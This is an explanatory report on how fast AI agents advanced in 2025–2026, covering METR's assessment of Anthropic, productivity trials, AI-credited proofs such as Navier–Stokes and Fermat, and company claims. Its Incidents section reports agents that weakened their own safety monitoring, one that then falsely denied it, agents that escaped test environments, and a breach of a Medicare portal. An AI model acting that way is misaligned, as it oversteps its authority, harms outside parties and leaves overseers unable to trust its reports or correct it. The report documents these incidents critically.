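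Delegation can also hide progress, because people try better agents on harder work, and the success rate may stay flat or even fall. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This figure is an estimate based on what people requested, and the agents may not have completed the work. All the paper's authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors.

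The rates for both task lengths rose a lot between March and October, and so did scores on fixed benchmarks, so agents almost certainly improved at this work. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much of the doubling comes from better agents and how much from better choices about what to give them.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, for three months of access. If output is proportional to headcount, someone who considers the headcount trade even thinks that six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, a gain of about 67% per person. The question was hypothetical, so respondents faced no consequences for overstating what they would give up.

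In interviews, the same researchers criticised agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop" (low-quality generated material). They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

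Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's report on an index Anthropic created. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, it found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The index weights tasks by how long people would need to do them, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

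Such measures don't show whether AI models are improving faster as a result. METR tried to find out by sending its own staff into Anthropic, and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal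 systems.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam also used. METR compared how fast this score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
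| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier speed, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

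The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where models were already doing best. It also assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. If points became easier to gain as models improved, the scale would account for some of the acceleration, as Fithian found for part of METR's time-horizon graph.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI assistance. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one.

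Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgment of how much AI contributed.

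METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

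A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, goes further and thinks Anthropic has already met the condition.

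### Why faster coding doesn't speed up research equally

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only one part of research, so research did not become eight times faster.

Suppose a researcher spends ten days on a project: four writing code, three waiting for a model to train, and three choosing the experiment and interpreting the results. If an agent writes the code eight times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the whole project takes 6.5 days, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take six days.

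The researcher can finish more projects by starting the next one while the first model trains. Each project now takes 3.5 days of the researcher's own time instead of seven, so the number of finished projects doubles. If agents also halve the time for choosing and interpreting, the researcher needs only two days per project, but each project still occupies the GPUs for three. The team can then finish one project every three days, about 2.3 times as many as at the start, although the researcher has time for 3.5 times as many. Computing power has become the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the whole process.

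OpenAI similarly wrote in September that it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. The number of experiments per person running them reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that in OpenAI's November graphs, lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good and should have produced a similar speed-up. The argument is reasonable but far from decisive, because researchers could be running better experiments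 instead of more of them, and OpenAI may have more ideas for experiments than GPUs to run them.

Others think the growth in code implies a large effect. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that a line of code is as useful, and as concise, as it was before 2025. If agents write three lines where a person would write one, much of the eightfold increase disappears. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. Even if the estimate of researchers' output is correct, it does not directly give the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power.

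METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This is compatible with the example above, because agents can speed up one step after another and the pace keeps rising until they reach a step they can't speed up.

### How well people judge their own speed

One simple way to measure how agents affect work is to ask the people who use them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and had made them about three times as fast. METR expected the speed estimate to be higher, because people use agents for some tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher who produces ten charts in the time one used to take has gained little if only one of them is useful.

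Larger claims are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a reported fourfold gain from Claude Mythos. Taken literally, the figure means that AI helps Anthropic as much as making its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

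The slowdown finding is now out of date. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and programmers who know a project well have less to gain from help. The misjudgment is still relevant, because there is no evidence that people have since become better at guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight, citing this difficulty, the small sample and the framing of the questions.

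METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. In February 2026, it reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

METR believes AI helped more than the trial measured, because the trial had become hard to run. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut four of them to 20 minutes and leave the other six unchanged. AI would save 27% of the total time. If the programmer submitted only the six unchanged tasks, the trial would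 find no saving.

It has also become harder to measure how long programmers spend on a task. Someone who runs three agents on different tasks and answers email while they work can't easily say how many minutes went into each task. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were weak evidence of how much faster, and it began redesigning the experiment. Its later assessment of Anthropic avoided these problems by measuring how fast the models improved, but this approach had no control group.

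### Incidents

Success rates leave out what else an agent did while completing a task. An agent that completes the task but also damages a system it should not have touched may count as a success.

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service on which it trains models, then restored it with significant restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's staff did 77% more safety and alignment work in September than in January, partly because of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents' success rates don't reflect research lost to a shutdown or staff reassigned to prevent another.

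Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*). On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

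These agents were skilled enough to go further than anyone had authorised, and a more capable agent could do the same and cause more harm. An exam or a timed task would hardly reveal this weakness, but an employer needs to know about it before leaving an agent alone with important systems. The false denial is more serious than the false reports of completed work that Smyth and colleagues found, because it concerned the monitoring that people rely on to catch an agent's other mistakes.

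The number of published cases is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. OpenAI published only the cases it found and chose to disclose, while EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents allegedly escaped their testing environments. Agents at OpenAI ran for about 46 hours per researcher per day in October, so even 80 incidents would be a tiny fraction of all sessions, but a single incident can affect people outside the company.

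In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government did not hear about the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

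## Mathematical and scientific results credited to agents

OpenAI's figures for its own agents depend on a model's judgment of which tasks succeeded, whereas a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If the problem was open, the agent also can't have learned the solution from its training data.

The problem has to be open, and sometimes a solution exists that hardly anyone knows about. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected Paul Erdős's problems and worked out what the ambiguous ones were supposed to mean. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's website, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. An overlooked solution is much less likely for a famous problem that hundreds of specialists follow.

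### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or agents can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run this check on a published proof, so readers don't have to trust a company's claim that the mathematics is correct.

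The check can still mislead if the formal statement differs from the intended one. For example, a theorem about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is trivially true because there aren't any. The kernel can also have a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let through a very short, invalid proof of that theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the next version fixed it. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk because it is unlikely to have the same bug.

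Checking a proof in Lean can't show who had the idea for it or how many attempts failed first. Both matter in judging the claim that agents do doctoral-level research.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is:

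∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (which tends to smooth out motion) and *f* an outside force. In a breakdown, or singularity, the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, and its centre moves faster and faster as it shrinks. The energy can stay finite because the fast region gets so small. As a simplified example, if a region's width halves and its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy halves.

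The prize rules require the force on the fluid to be smooth. One can easily write down a flow that breaks down and solve the equation for the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too. The agents had to find a flow in which the other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel almost exactly, leaving a smooth force.

OpenAI's staff directed the work throughout. On 1 September they heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows never break down and others to prove that smooth flows can break down. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by proving that smooth flows can break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

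The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this help found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

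If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about a hundred years. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the output from all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 43% of that output, or $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

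According to OpenAI, the agents came up with the flow and the proof, while people chose the problem and decided when to concentrate on it. Staff made the important decision to drop the other targets after recognising that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising one. Agents failed to make this kind of change of direction in the shadow evaluations.

### The dispute over credit

Some of the ideas came from people outside OpenAI. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with realising that the outside force might be enough to make the equations break down. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach. They used Anthropic's models and, on 15 August, proved that the Euler equations with an outside force can break down.

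Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI confirms that the rumours it heard related to the pair, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also says that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result needs no outside force.

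A computer check can't settle this. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its staff learned from the rumour that problems of this difficulty were now within reach, which is valuable to know when deciding where to spend millions of dollars. But experts had known about the general approach and had not finished the proof, so the agents' contribution was large on either account.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Two specialists worked with the models for months, and it is difficult to say how much they and the models each contributed.

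### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes the result as the first complete computer-checked proof. The agents completed a very long project that people had expected to take years, though they discovered no new theorem of note. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human effort to formalize the proof, which is funded until 2029.

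Translating a proof into Lean is hard because mathematicians skip steps they find obvious and rely on earlier results that nobody has yet put into code. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. One Anthropic researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally gave the agents instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But people had already supplied Wiles's argument, a textbook-style account of it, a large library of proved theorems and part of a plan from Buzzard's project. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier human work.

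The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng's group at Columbia University. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the platform breaks a large theorem into small pieces and records which pieces depend on which. An agent could pick an unproved statement and work on it without remembering the whole project. This is strong evidence that a better harness can make long projects possible, at least when a program can check each piece.

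Agents also reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several that were false. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement after arguing that a case was fine, and another agent found the error by computing that case. The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. They estimated that one step would take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that their agents were also poor at predicting how long work would take.

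When the last piece was done, a person on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised. An agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This is much more careful than most of the reports Smyth and colleagues collected, but it is only one example, and Claude chose most of the excerpts Anthropic published.

Anthropic then recompiled everything and ran two outside tools. One confirmed that the proved statement was the intended one and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The other, a separately written kernel, also accepted the proof. Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement", although The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

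The result is correct but hard to use. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files duplicate a statement in another file word for word, and 19% of the files needed repairs after a single update of Lean and its library. Claude itself judged that the code would fail most of the mechanical rules for entry into Lean's main library. Buzzard's team is working toward a different goal, a version that people can read and build on.

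*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof using general tools and a shared database. This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. Prove2Me had apparently made up for a weakness that newer models, or a simpler harness with more agents, could overcome. It also helped that the team now knew the job was possible.

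### How many famous problems have fallen

Counting solutions on a list that doesn't depend on what AI companies announce helps show whether a few spectacular cases are exceptions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

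The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. Three recent results give an idea of the range:

- On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.
- In October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it didn't properly credit earlier human work.
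- In papers dated 4 December, too late for the count, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), written before the autumn results, argued that AI's successes were generally counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. A counterexample disproves a general claim with a single case, so a long search might find one without much understanding. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

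The point about known techniques has held up better, but it applies to people too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" used one of Sauer's own tricks. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

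### Published successes and unpublished failures

Companies announce the problems their agents solve and say much less about the ones they fail to solve. In August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, which covers only the problems the model solved. A commenter on Understanding AI recalls that OpenAI's Noam Brown mentioned other attempts that failed, and guesses that the model solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

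OpenAI's next large release was more informative. On 6 October it published papers on 372 open problems, and in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts about 234 of the 372 (63%) as fully solved, which is roughly 6% of the problems the model was given. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

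Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so people gave far less direction than they had on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so this is hard to check. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, the total spending was about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results.

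The success rate depends mostly on who chose the problems and how hard they are.

| Problems | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| First Proof, second round | 7 of 10, by four AI systems together |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 3 of 50, by the count on Understanding AI |
| OpenAI's October release | 372 of about 4,000, including partial solutions |

Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers to the First Proof test, Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. The 70% result is for four systems combined, so a single system may have done worse. The problems on the FrontierMath list had no known solution when Epoch AI chose them, which distinguishes the list from the benchmark that OpenAI called saturated.

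A low success rate does little harm in mathematics because a computer can discard the failures, but in most sciences discarding them is expensive. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 discoveries, of which ten are right, and reviewers accept all ten but also wrongly accept 5% of the other 990. Of the about 60 accepted discoveries, five out of six would be false. Finding the correct ones would require about 60 experiments, which could take years. If the proposals were theorems that a computer could check, the ten correct ones would remain and almost nothing else.

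Agents' success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well they do research in general. It is consistent with the paper rejections in the shadow evaluations.

### Compared with what Ph.D. holders achieve

Publishing only successes can hide how often a system fails, but it doesn't make the published proofs less impressive, because the system still had to find them. One of the October papers gives a 199-page, computer-checked proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had excluded zeros from only a thin, narrowing sliver of that region. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

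Mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they try and publish mainly what works. A person who solved 6% of several thousand major open problems would be a great mathematician, and most people with a mathematics doctorate never solve one. The agents' results go far beyond the original contribution a doctorate requires. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls even the weaker results of early summer an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

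This case is strong if limited to proving theorems. A doctoral candidate also has to find a worthwhile question and explain the answer. People had posed nearly all of these problems, often decades ago, and the problems were famous enough that they were already known to be worth solving.

Explanation matters because other mathematicians have to build on a result. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, sees no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do "all sorts of new things" with them. Absorbing that many papers will take people far longer than it took the model to write them. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reported in August that paper submissions had doubled in some areas of mathematics in under a year, but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure.

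### Results from laboratories

Outside mathematics, people still do much of the work of confirming a result. *Robin* (2025), by Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, describes a system of agents that looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People built the system and chose the disease. The agents proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris, and suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. People ran the experiments, which showed that the drug helped cells in a dish to clear debris. The agents analysed the data and proposed a follow-up experiment. Only clinical trials can show whether the drug helps patients.

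Agents have also designed proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, a common first step toward a drug. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) explains that Claude did this by running specialised open-source models made by other scientists, with up to $10,000 of computing per target. A program can predict whether such a protein will attach, but confirming the prediction requires making the protein in a laboratory and measuring the result. Anthropic is now co-sponsoring a competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

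Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. The working devices are good evidence that the designs are sound, but it is hard to say how independently the model can do this without knowing how many designs failed or how much engineers helped.

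## Company claims compared with the evidence

Anthropic's report of three working devices leaves out the failures, but it describes objects that an engineer could inspect. Many of the best-known claims about agents are instead job titles, prices or forecasts, and a reader has to decide what would make one of these true before checking it.

### Two predictions for 2025

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before the Axios column, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*

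Altman said that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The first part was almost certain to come true, since one company using one agent to answer customers' emails would have been enough. The second part is testable because companies know what they produce, and the evidence from 2025 is mostly against it. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI in METR's trial early that year, and in October the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A material change did come in 2026, at least at Anthropic, which METR judged to be improving its models about twice as fast as before. Altman was about a year early, and the best evidence still comes from companies that build the agents.

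Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a bolder prediction the same month, saying on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could be "a sort of mid-level engineer", as Fortune (2025) reported. At the end of January he repeated the forecast and called such an AI "potentially one of the most important innovations in history", according to Fortune.

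A mid-level engineer takes a vague request, finds out what colleagues actually want, and changes code that other people depend on, usually without breaking it. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best agents of late 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours, so it would have failed about half of the self-contained tasks of that length. Those tasks are easier than the engineer's job because somebody has already specified them. The prediction was wrong for 2025 as a statement about a job. It was right only in that agents could write a lot of useful code.

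Agents may not have reached that standard in October 2026 either, when OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Zuckerberg also expected such an AI to be "really expensive to run" at first, and he has been largely right so far.

### A research assistant for $20,000 a month

In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was planning three kinds of agent. The Decoder listed the monthly prices as $2,000 for an agent for "high-income knowledge workers", $10,000 for a software developer and $20,000 for a Ph.D.-level research assistant. OpenAI had told some investors that agents could eventually bring in 20% to 25% of its revenue, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*. OpenAI had shared these plans with investors but had not promised the public anything.

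An agent priced at $20,000 a month would cost $240,000 a year, more than most people with doctorates earn. To justify that price, it would have to produce research worth about as much as a well-paid scientist's. The shadow evaluations are the closest test of this. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits for six days, equivalent to $15,000 a month, plus the cost of GPUs. Both papers failed, although the model came out more than a year after the plan was reported.

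The price of "Ph.D.-level" agents now looks less exaggerated than the label. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices, or about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days. OpenAI's researchers don't pay these prices, so this doesn't prove that customers would. But it suggests that agents can be worth a lot to people who direct them and check their work, even if the agents can't replace a scientist.

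### GPT-5 as an expert

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman compared using it to talking to a Ph.D.-level expert in any subject. The comparison was fair if it means answering exam questions as well as a specialist. OpenAI's o1 had already outscored the doctorate holders OpenAI recruited to take GPQA Diamond almost a year earlier. GPT-5 answered only a quarter of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but hardly any single person could do better across its hundred subjects.

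People expect experts not only to answer questions but also to notice when a question is the wrong one, admit uncertainty, and take responsibility for their advice. An exam with an answer key tests only the answers. The claim that GPT-5 is an expert rests on two inferences, first from "answers these questions as well as people with doctorates" to "knows what they know", and then to "is an expert". The second inference needs evidence that GPT-5's exam scores could not provide.

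### The automated research intern

Altman made a more checkable prediction in October 2025. According to eWeek, he said OpenAI would have an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable "AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first deadline.

The claim is probably true by OpenAI's own definition, which covers well-specified tasks of up to several days under human direction. OpenAI's researchers use agents for such work constantly, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week is outside evidence that agents can complete self-contained tasks of that length. But the definition includes no minimum success rate, so an agent that completes one multi-day task in five could satisfy it. OpenAI also chose the target, defined it and decided it had been reached.

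"Intern" is a better description than "Ph.D.-level" because people expect interns to need supervision. But a human intern usually learns what colleagues want over the summer and needs less help by the end. Epoch AI's agents had to infer the organization's standards from documents and old examples, and none produced work that a manager would have accepted.

OpenAI's target for 2028 is a system that works without supervision. eWeek reports that OpenAI has admitted it doesn't yet know how to reach that target safely, and has said it may slow or stop development if its safeguards are inadequate.

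### The "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model" (longer quotation in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

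Some of this caution disappeared in the coverage. Android Authority noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, but Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. This is understandable, since OpenAI's president was speaking at the company's own launch.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra doesn't meet that definition. Its work matched or beat the freelancer's on about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and much valuable work, such as nursing and construction, is physical. OpenAI also reported no score for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026).

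Brockman had a looser idea of AGI. He had once expected it to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). On that view, no test result could show that the era hasn't begun. Gizmodo recalled that Altman had said earlier in the year that AGI was "not a super useful term", and this episode somewhat supports him.

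### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

Much of the argument over Astra concerned OpenAI's claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. They require no specialist knowledge, so even a perfect score is not evidence of doctoral-level ability in any field.

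ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how agents are compared with people. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games before the launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent scores well by completing levels without using many more actions than the baseline.

Some people can solve each game, but not necessarily everyone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%. The baseline also leaves out people who gave up on a level, so a score near 100% is well above the average person's.

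The same post, from July 2026, explains why the harness matters so much. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reconstruct its plan from a record of past actions and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

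OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from earlier moves and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called *compaction*. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

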